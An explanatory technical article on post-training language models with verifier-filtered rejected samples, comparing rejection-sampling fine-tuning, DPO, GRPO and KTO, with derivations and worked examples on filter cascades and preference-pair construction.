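# Offline preference learning from filtered rejected samples compared with online reinforcement learning for language models

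## What is a rejected sample, and how can a model learn from it?

Offline preference learning from rejected samples trains a language model on outputs that an earlier filtering step discarded. A language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so asking it the same question several times can yield different answers. During post-training, the stage that follows general training on a large body of text, developers sample many answers to each question, check them, and keep the ones that pass. On hard questions, far more answers fail than pass, and the developer has already done the work of generating and checking them. Training methods differ in what they do with the failed answers and in whether they sample new answers from the model as training continues.

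### One prompt and eight answers

Suppose a model samples eight answers to the prompt "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The correct answer is 24. One sample factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, adds one to each exponent, and multiplies 4 by 3 by 2 to get 24. Another finds the same factorisation but multiplies the exponents without adding one, and gets 6. A third lists the divisors one by one, leaves out 360 itself, and gets 23. The other five are further off or stop before reaching a number.

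In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model with adjustable weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The program that compares each final number with 24 is a verifier, a term that also covers unit tests for code and separate models used to judge responses. A filter uses the verifier's results to decide which samples to keep, which here leaves one accepted sample and seven discarded samples. Many pipelines chain several checks into a filter cascade, in which an answer that fails one check never reaches the next.

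Papers in this field use "rejected" both for a response that failed a filter and for the worse response in a training pair. A response that failed a filter becomes the rejected side of a pair only when someone pairs it with a better response to the same prompt, and many are never paired.

Three methods use the eight answers differently. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains only on the accepted answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs, each containing the accepted answer and a discarded one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) scores all eight, updates the policy, and then samples new answers from it.

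### Training on the accepted answer alone

The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics. When a distribution is hard to sample directly, one can draw from a simpler distribution and keep only the draws that pass a test. As Lambert explains in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, the target distribution for language models is that of high-quality answers. The current model generates candidate answers, and a reward model (a model trained to score answers) filters them. OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat models both used the technique.

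Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, called the mathematical variant RFT. They first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each fine-tuned model then generated 100 solutions to every training question. The filter removed solutions with a wrong final answer or with arithmetic that failed when Python recomputed it. Of the remaining solutions, it kept one for each distinct list of equations. The team then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on both the human solutions and the filtered ones. For the model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the test questions rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), which Yuan and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety. On average, 88.7 of its 100 solutions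 to a question were correct, but only 2.78 of those were distinct.

Such a filter discards most of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions. On average, 53.3 of its 100 solutions were correct, and about five of those were distinct. The filter removed about 47 solutions because they were wrong, and nearly all the correct ones because they repeated a solution it had already kept. A discarded sample can therefore be correct, and one removed only as a duplicate should not be used as the rejected response in a preference pair.

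What RFT does to the policy is easiest to see in a common notation from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO. It writes the training methods discussed here as one kind of gradient. Leaving out the division by answer length, that gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the training samples, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that makes $y$ more probable, and $w$ sets the strength and sign of that change. In RFT, $w$ is 1 for every accepted answer and 0 for every discarded one, so discarded answers contribute nothing to the update. The seven failures can lose probability only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and the accepted answer now takes a larger share. Some may not lose any. The answer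 that ended on 6 opens with the same factorisation as the accepted answer, so training on the accepted answer may well raise the probability of most of the failed answer's text too.

### The reward objective and the KL penalty

To count a failure against the policy, a method needs an objective that can push probabilities down as well as up. The usual one comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trace its breakthrough to the InstructGPT paper of 2022, which fine-tuned a model on human-written answers, fitted a reward model to human rankings of responses, and then trained the language model to score well with that reward model. The last stage maximises

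$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ scores response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

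$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy moves away. The positive number $\beta$ controls the penalty's strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

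Because the policy generates discrete tokens, this objective is not directly differentiable. The standard solution was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples from the policy throughout training. PPO works, but it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train for the same objective with an ordinary classification loss on pairs. The derivation is short.

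Fix a prompt $x$, write out the KL term, and divide everything by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution, in which each response keeps its reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward:

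$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the minimisation gives

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big] - \log Z(x).$$

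The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its lowest value, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

In the divisor problem, lowering $\beta$ raises the optimal policy's pass rate. Suppose the reference model passes the verifier one time in eight, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The optimal policy then passes 28% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 51% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

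The formula is no use for training as it stands, because nobody can sum over every possible text to get $Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues therefore ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Preferences enter through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The model puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ at

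$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and it cancels. That cancellation is also why the two halves of a pair must share a prompt. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and write $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the reward that this policy implies, without the term that cancels. Ask for the weights that make the recorded preferences most likely, and the result is the DPO loss, which for a single pair is

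$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all the recorded pairs. It no longer needs a reward model or new samples. The loss still reflects the KL penalty through $\beta$ and the reference model.

One training step on a pair raises $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ and lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)$. At the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so both implied rewards are zero, the sigmoid is one half and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The weight shrinks slowly as the implied reward of the chosen response rises above that of the rejected one. At $\beta=0.1$, the sigmoid drops from 0.5 to 0.1 only after the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Small changes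 per token can produce a factor this large, since the probability of a response is a product over what may be hundreds of tokens. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting and found that the language model could degenerate.

The Bradley–Terry model describes judges who sometimes prefer the worse answer, which causes a problem when the labels come from a verifier. If an accepted answer has reward 1 and a rejected one has reward 0, the model predicts that the accepted answer wins 73% of comparisons, but under a verifier it wins all of them. The likelihood of these labels keeps rising as the gap between the two responses widens, so no finite gap minimises the loss. Where training ends then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, rather than being fixed by $\beta$ as in the original objective. A related loss, IPO, avoids this problem. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues,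 2024) gives a form of IPO that penalises the squared distance between the log-probability gap and a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, so widening the gap beyond the target increases the loss.

The divisor problem gives up to seven pairs, one for each discarded answer. In their mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues randomly draw one correct and one incorrect answer for each prompt and do not use the others.

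Rafailov and colleagues released DPO in May 2023, when many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that people didn't find data and settings that worked until about that autumn. The open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted much further research.

### Scoring the whole group with GRPO

GRPO descends from PPO and keeps sampling in the training loop. PPO needs to know whether an answer did better than expected, and it trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to supply the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* dropped that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

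$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

For the divisor problem, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.125\times 0.875}\approx 0.331$. The accepted answer has an advantage of $0.875/0.331\approx 2.65$, and each discarded answer has $-0.125/0.331\approx -0.38$. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gets 2.47 and −0.35.) If four answers had passed, each accepted answer would have had an advantage of 1 and each discarded answer −1, so training reinforces an accepted answer much more strongly when it is the only one.

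The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big\}\right],$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens and

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

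compares the current probability of token $t$ with its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the version of the policy that generated the group. The ratio lets a trainer take several steps on one group. The clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction. If the trainer takes only one step per group, the ratio is 1 and the clipping does nothing. The KL penalty sits in the objective itself, token by token, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward.

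GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The answer that ended on 6 factorised 360 correctly and then made a multiplication error, and both steps receive −0.38. The accepted answer contains the same correct factorisation with a weight of +2.65, which offsets the penalty on that step.

In the original experiments, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made one update per batch. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards in that run came from a trained reward model. Using an answer checker's verdict as the reward became common later, especially after DeepSeek-R1 applied GRPO at scale in 2025. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that many training runs for reasoning models now switch the KL penalty off. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, to avoid giving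 extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers agree. The advantages in the example would then be 0.875 and −0.125. Lambert points out that a hard prompt with a single success also loses this extra weight, though it may be the one most worth learning from.

In the common notation, the first update on the divisor problem looks like this:

| | RFT | DPO, one pair, β = 0.1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
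| Weight on the accepted answer | 1 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| Weight on the discarded answers | 0 | −0.05 for the one in the pair, 0 for the other six | −0.38 for each of the seven |

The rows differ in which answers carry a negative weight. The strength of the weights cannot be compared across methods, because each method has its own learning rate and averaging.

### Prompts on which every answer gets the same verdict

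If all eight answers fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the advantage formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software commonly adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All eight advantages are then zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient. A KL penalty, if the run has one, still pulls the policy towards the reference model, but that pull doesn't depend on whether the answers pass.

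DPO also learns nothing from a prompt whose eight samples all fail or all succeed, because it needs both a chosen and a rejected response to form a pair. Lanchantin and colleagues skip such prompts, which removed roughly half the samples in each batch of their mathematics data. RFT learns nothing from eight failures either, but eight successes give it eight training examples, most of which probably reinforce what the model already does.

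Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem one time in eight will fail all eight attempts 34% of the time, and one that solves it one time in a hundred will do so 92% of the time. Sampling more answers per prompt makes such groups less common, and a finer reward also helps. For open-ended requests, whose answers no checker can verify, Lanchantin and colleagues use numerical scores from a reward model and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, which almost always yields a pair.

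### When the samples are drawn

The terms "offline" and "online" describe when samples are generated, which is a separate choice from the loss. People often call DPO the offline method and GRPO the online one because that is how each usually runs.

Lanchantin and colleagues specify the timing with one number, $s$, which is how many updates the policy receives before its weights are copied to the sampling model again. Training is offline when all samples are generated before the first update, so $s$ is infinite. This matches the older definition in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), which is learning from previously collected data without further collection. Training is online when $s=1$, so each update uses samples from the latest weights. Values in between are semi-online, and Lanchantin and colleagues tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates.

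Samples are on-policy when they come from the current distribution of the policy being trained, and off-policy when they come from any other distribution, such as that of an earlier version of the policy, a different model or a human writer.

The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. The eight divisor answers came from the policy itself, so they are on-policy for the first update. That update changes the policy, but offline training keeps using the same answers, and the mismatch between them and the current policy grows as training proceeds. Other offline data are off-policy from the start. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a form of RFT in which a teacher model such as GPT-4, rather than the student, writes all the candidate solutions. A run can also be online in a loose sense and still partly off-policy if it mixes new samples with old ones.

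Papers define "online" differently. Xu and colleagues call a run online if it collects data more than once, which includes everything described above as semi-online. They reserve "on-policy" for runs that collect data at every step. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that methods which collect data in batches after each model update are, strictly speaking, only partially online. When a paper uses the term "online DPO", it helps to check how often the samples changed.

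Running DPO online does not require changing the loss. The trainer samples a group of answers from the current policy, checks them with the verifier, forms a pair, makes one update, and repeats the process with the updated policy. Lanchantin and colleagues did this with $s=1$. *DeepSeekMath* similarly ran RFT online, sampling from the current policy and keeping the sample weights of 1 and 0.

GRPO is harder to move from online to offline training. It takes its probability ratio and clipping from PPO, which uses them to account for slightly stale samples. But Lanchantin and colleagues note that the proof behind PPO's correction relies on an advantage for each step, while GRPO uses one advantage for the whole answer. They found no proof for that case and kept their own GRPO runs strictly on-policy.

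Large training runs do not quite meet the strict definition either. As Lambert describes, they often use separate programs, running asynchronously, to generate samples and compute updates. The copy of the model that generates samples may lag by a few updates, and even with identical weights the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Much of what is called online reinforcement learning is therefore slightly off-policy.

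## How are preference pairs built from each filter stage?

A filter cascade supplies both the preferred and the rejected sample in a preference pair, whether the samples come from one early batch or from a policy that keeps changing. In *CRAFT*, Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues (2026) give full counts for one such cascade. They were training a model at Amazon to answer questions about advertising campaigns by writing programs that call the company's internal data services. No human-written solutions existed for tasks this long, so teacher models (existing models whose outputs train another model) generated more than 100,000 candidate solutions. Each contained a plan in business language and a program to carry it out.

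Three gates then filtered the candidates. The execution gate ran each program and rejected those with syntax errors, failed service calls or timeouts. The completeness gate rejected outputs that were empty or lacked a figure the user had asked for. The last gate, an ensemble of judge models, checked for mismatches between the prompt, the plan and the code. About 15,100 solutions passed all three.

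| Gate | Solutions reaching it | Removed | Pass rate at this gate | Share of all discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 100,000 | 42,100 | 57.9% | 49.6% |
| Completeness | 57,900 | 20,500 | 64.6% | 24.1% |
| Reasoning judge | 37,400 | 22,300 | 40.4% | 26.3% |

Kolekar and colleagues report only the numbers removed, because each filter receives only the solutions that passed the previous ones. The other columns are calculated from those numbers, assuming the total was exactly 100,000. Execution failures make up half of the discards, but the judge rejected the largest share of the solutions that reached it, six in ten.

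The team fine-tuned a model with 120 billion parameters on the accepted solutions and then ran GRPO on it, with eight new samples per prompt. The GRPO reward measured much the same things as the gates, with terms for execution, well-formed tool calls, agreement between plan and code, and a judge's assessment. A solution that failed to execute could not earn a good total from the judge's score alone. The trained model's composite quality score exceeded that of a model given the full documentation in its prompt by 2.6 percentage points after fine-tuning and 9.6 points after GRPO. Neither stage trained on the 84,900 discarded solutions, so these results don't show what preference training on them would have added.

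CRAFT's discards could have been used in DPO pairs, but not in GRPO. Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that DPO compares fixed texts that any model may have written, whereas GRPO's probability ratio requires answers generated by the policy itself. Teacher models wrote the discards, so pairs built from them would be off-policy from the first update.

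### From a filter log to pairs

To turn a cascade's output into pairs, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Log every sample with its prompt, the model version that generated it, and its rejection stage, meaning the first check it failed.
2. Set aside samples whose rejection had nothing to do with quality, such as duplicates and victims of a server outage.
3. Remove repeated texts within each prompt, and drop any text that appears among both the accepted and the discarded samples.
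4. Group the remaining samples by prompt. Wherever a group has at least one accepted sample, pair the accepted samples with the discarded ones.
5. Cap the number of pairs per prompt, and balance or weight the rejection stages.
6. If the samples contain text from tools, compute the loss only on the tokens that the model wrote.

Leaving out candidates rejected for reasons other than quality can change the dataset a great deal. In *PIPE-Cypher*, Ranganath and Raghavendra (2026) built a pipeline that generates test questions for graph databases, each with a matching query, and logged every rejected candidate. Of the 1,925 rejected candidates, 71% failed the duplicate and diversity controls, 25% had queries that returned no rows, and 3.5% failed a judge model's check.

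Suppose a cascade like CRAFT's receives eight samples for one prompt. Three fail to execute, two run but return nothing, two fail the judge, and one passes every gate. Pairing the accepted sample with each discarded one gives 7 pairs. In general, with $A$ accepted samples and $N_k$ samples that first failed at gate $k$, the number of pairs is

$$A\,(N_1+N_2+N_3).$$

A prompt yields the most pairs when half its samples pass. Four accepted and four discarded samples give 16 pairs, more than twice as many as in the example. Without a cap, most of the data therefore comes from prompts of medium difficulty, and little comes from hard prompts, where few samples pass.

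The pairs also inherit the cascade's mix of failures. Three of the 7 pairs contrast the accepted sample with a program that did not run. One remedy comes from Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TriPhysBench*, who trained models to answer physics questions about videos. Their questions fall into two subtasks, and they multiply the loss on each pair from subtask $c$ by

$$w_c=\frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{2\,|\mathcal{P}_c|},$$

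where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of all pairs and $|\mathcal{P}_c|$ the number from that subtask. Both subtasks then carry the same total weight. The same formula works for rejection stages, with the 2 replaced by the number of stages. If each of CRAFT's discards supplied one pair, the weights would be 0.67 for execution failures, 1.38 for incomplete outputs and 1.27 for judge rejections. Equal totals are only a starting point, since some kinds of failure may teach the policy more than others.

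Pairs can also carry weight according to how far apart their two responses are. *Ada-RS* (2026) assumes a numerical reward for each sample and keeps a candidate pair with probability

$$p=\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta-\Delta_{\max}}{\beta_{\mathrm{rs}}}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the pair's two rewards, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest such difference, and $\beta_{\mathrm{rs}}$ sets how strict the selection is. The pair with the widest gap always survives. With $\beta_{\mathrm{rs}}=0.25$, a pair whose gap is 0.5 smaller survives 13.5% of the time. The rule does nothing for a reward that only records pass or fail, because every accepted–discarded pair then has the same gap.

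### Ranking failures by how far they got

The eight samples contain more pairs if failing at a later filter stage counts as better than failing at an earlier one. A program that returns nothing would then rank above one that does not run, and a program that fails the judge would rank above both. This adds 3 × 2 pairs of empty outputs over execution failures, 3 × 2 of judge rejections over execution failures, and 2 × 2 of judge rejections over empty outputs, raising the total from 7 to 23.

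Earlier work on reinforcement learning for code also graded failures this way. *CodeRL* (2022) distinguished compile errors, runtime errors, failed tests and passed tests. It trained a separate critic model to predict which of these four outcomes a program would produce, and used the critic's internal representations to estimate rewards. *RLTF* (2023) divided Python errors more finely, by which part of the code was at fault. It penalizes a specific line for an out-of-range index and the whole program for a timeout, but applies neither penalty for an unclosed triple quote.

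When grades are turned into pairs, every pair has the same weight at the first DPO update, so the net push on a sample is the number of pairs in which it is chosen minus the number in which it is rejected. A graded reward need not have this side effect.

| Sample | Net push with 7 pairs | Net push with 23 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The accepted sample | +7 | +7 |
| Each of the two judge rejections | −1 | +4 |
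| Each of the two empty outputs | −1 | 0 |
| Each of the three execution failures | −1 | −5 |

With all 23 pairs, the update pushes up two answers that the judge rejected, and their combined push of 8 exceeds that of the accepted answer. A developer can prevent this by giving the 16 extra pairs a lower weight. Each of the two answers is preferred in five of the extra pairs and rejected in favor of the accepted answer in one other pair, so any weight below one fifth keeps its net push negative.

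Lower weights do not help if the ranking itself is wrong, and a cascade's log is not enough to check the ranking because the cascade stops at the first failure. Each sample's results on the execution, output and judge gates can be written in order, with 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure and "?" for a gate that was not run. The accepted sample is then (1, 1, 1), a judge rejection (1, 1, 0), an empty output (1, 0, ?) and an execution failure (0, ?, ?). The accepted sample is at least as good as any other on every gate, whatever the missing results would have been. A judge rejection is at least as good as an execution failure on every gate only if the judge would have rejected the failed program too. Each of the 16 extra comparisons depends on a missing verdict in this way.

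In CRAFT's setting, a program that fails an early filter could easily have passed the later check it never reached. For example, one program might follow a sound plan but crash on a misspelled column name, while another might run without errors but report clicks when the user asked for purchases. Ranking by stage places the second program higher, even though the first needs only one word changed.

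Stopping early doesn't affect which samples are accepted, but it loses information needed to compare the failures with one another. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) explains that a program that fails any test is incorrect, so a low-compute filter can remove obvious failures before a more compute-intensive model scores the rest. CRAFT's judge compares the prompt, the plan and the code, none of which requires a successful run, so it could in principle assess the early failures as well. That would raise the number of judged solutions from 37,400 to 100,000, about 2.7 times as many. A check that needs less compute is to judge a few hundred randomly chosen execution failures. If the judge rejects nearly all of them, few judge-over-execution pairs will be in the wrong order.

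Stage labels are coarse even when the verdicts are correct. *DHRCL* (2026), a method that trains code models with hierarchical rewards, gives each program the first label that applies: syntax error, runtime error, timeout, wrong answer or accepted. Training reduced syntax errors, runtime errors and timeouts by about 40% each compared with the base model. Of the programs that still failed, 73% ran to completion but gave a wrong answer, and a stage ranking places all of these on the same level.

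### Partial orders over several verifiers

If every check runs on every sample, a developer can keep the comparisons that the verdicts support and leave the rest undecided. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) does this with Pareto dominance. One response dominates another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. In the paper's example of three programs and three tests, program 1 passes the first two tests, program 2 only the third, and program 3 only the first. Program 1 therefore dominates program 3. Program 2 is incomparable with both, because it passes a test that they fail and fails one that they pass.

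The usual reward for passing all the tests gives each program zero, so it doesn't reflect the improvement from program 3 to program 1. The usual reward for the fraction of tests passed does, but it also ranks program 1 above program 2, although the verdicts don't show that the first two tests matter more than the third.

Applying the rule to the eight samples requires the verdicts that the cascade skipped. Suppose the judge examines all eight and approves the reasoning of one sample that failed to execute and one that produced empty output. Suppose also that a program that does not run fails the completeness check.

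| Sample | Execution | Completeness | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge rejections (two) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty output A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty output B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Execution failure A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Execution failures B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 7 pairs with the accepted sample remain, as do 11 of the 16 pairs between failures. The other 5 drop out because neither judge rejection still dominates empty output A or execution failure A, and empty output B no longer dominates execution failure A. The full verdicts also add three pairs between samples rejected at the same stage: empty output A dominates B, and execution failure A dominates both B and C.

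These comparisons can feed ordinary DPO one pair at a time. Yamashita and colleagues instead train on all of them at once. They give each response $i$ a score $s_i$, the same implied reward that DPO uses. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings, turns the scores of $N$ responses into a probability for each complete ranking. For the ranking that puts response $a_1$ first, $a_2$ second and so on, the probability is

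$$P(a_1\succ a_2\succ\dots\succ a_N)=\frac{e^{s_{a_1}}}{e^{s_{a_1}}+\dots+e^{s_{a_N}}}\times\frac{e^{s_{a_2}}}{e^{s_{a_2}}+\dots+e^{s_{a_N}}}\times\dots\times\frac{e^{s_{a_{N-1}}}}{e^{s_{a_{N-1}}}+e^{s_{a_N}}}.$$

The formula builds a ranking from the top, repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its exponentiated score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all rankings consistent with the observed comparisons. In the three-program example, three of the six possible rankings put program 1 ahead of program 3, and their probabilities sum to $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_3})$. This sum doesn't depend on program 2's score and equals the DPO probability for a single pair. With several overlapping comparisons, the loss generally differs from a sum of DPO losses.

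A program can pass almost every test and still miss a required case, as a small synthetic task shows. The policy had to write a program that prints one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and a combined word for multiples of both. There was one test for each input from 1 to 60, and only 33 is a multiple of both. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained using GRPO with the fraction of passed tests as its reward passed 98.07% of the tests on average, but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. The policy trained on the partial order had a 99.28% chance.

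Results on ordinary benchmarks were closer. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The model trained with the joint loss solved 44.7% of the test problems. Using the same loss but ranking programs by the fraction of tests passed gave 42.0%, GRPO with a reward for passing every test gave 41.5%, and splitting the Pareto comparisons into separate DPO pairs gave 39.7%. On prompts with one to five checkable instructions, however, separate DPO pairs (61.0%) nearly matched the joint loss (61.3%) and beat GRPO with the all-pass reward (56.4%). All these runs drew new samples for every update, so they don't show how well the comparison rule works on an old log.

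A partial order can also leave a group with no training signal, because no response dominates another if each passes a check that the others fail.

### Prompts with no accepted sample

A prompt with no accepted sample gives DPO no preference pairs. If each prompt were sampled eight times at CRAFT's overall pass rate of 15.1%, at least 27% of prompts would have no accepted sample.

A developer can borrow the chosen response from another source. When none of a question's new candidates qualifies, Sun and colleagues use a verified solution from their earlier fine-tuning data. Some of those solutions came from a stronger model, which they ran on questions that their own model never answered correctly. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026) takes every chosen response from an existing dataset of tool calls, which are a model's requests to an outside program for data or an action.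 Six small models attempted the same calls, and their attempts became the rejected responses.

When the chosen and rejected responses come from different models, the policy can widen the gap between them by learning to tell the models' styles apart, without learning what made one answer correct. The response borrowed from another model may also be unlikely under the policy. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, added reference solutions, rewritten by a large Qwen model, to the training data for two smaller Qwen models. When they trained a DeepSeek model, adding samples from outside that model lowered its performance, so they used only its own.

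Another way out is a loss that does not need pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a good or bad label on each response. Write $r_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for how much more probable a response has become, and $z_0$ for an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Each response has a value

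$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta-z_0)\big) & \text{if accepted,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r_\theta)\big) & \text{if discarded,}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is $\lambda_D-v$ or $\lambda_U-v$. The estimate $z_0$ takes the place of the missing partner. Training reduces the loss by raising an accepted response above the policy's average drift or by lowering a discarded response below it.

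A prompt with eight failures now supplies eight training examples. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can correct for an uneven mix of labels. CRAFT has 5.6 discards for every accepted solution, so $\lambda_D$ would need to be 5.6 times $\lambda_U$ to give both sides equal total weight. Unlike DPO, KTO learns little from examples that the policy gets very wrong, because its update strength is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is largest when a response sits exactly at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. This limits the harm when such an example is mislabeled, but wastes the example when its label is correct. If a prompt has only failures, KTO lowers their probability without determining which responses should gain it.

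### Credit for part of an answer

Some discarded answers are mostly right, and labeling their parts separately lets training use the correct ones. Nechnech and colleagues add such labels to KTO. A large code model first splits each reference solution into functions and writes tests for them. The policy then fills in the function bodies eight times per problem. Each program gets a label from the problem's own tests, and each function gets a label from tests run with that function inserted into the otherwise correct reference program. A program with three good functions and one faulty one still gets a negative label as a whole, but its three good functions get positive labels.

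Unlike the cascade ranking, the method from Nechnech and colleagues accounts for missing verdicts. Nearly 17% of the testable functions ended up without a valid test. Those functions get an empty label and are left out of the function-level loss, so they never count as failures. In the data for the smallest model, about a tenth of the rows were programs that passed the problem's tests even though one of their functions failed its own. Keeping those function labels helped more than masking them. When a judge model replaced the function tests, it marked too many functions as failing and the trained model got worse.

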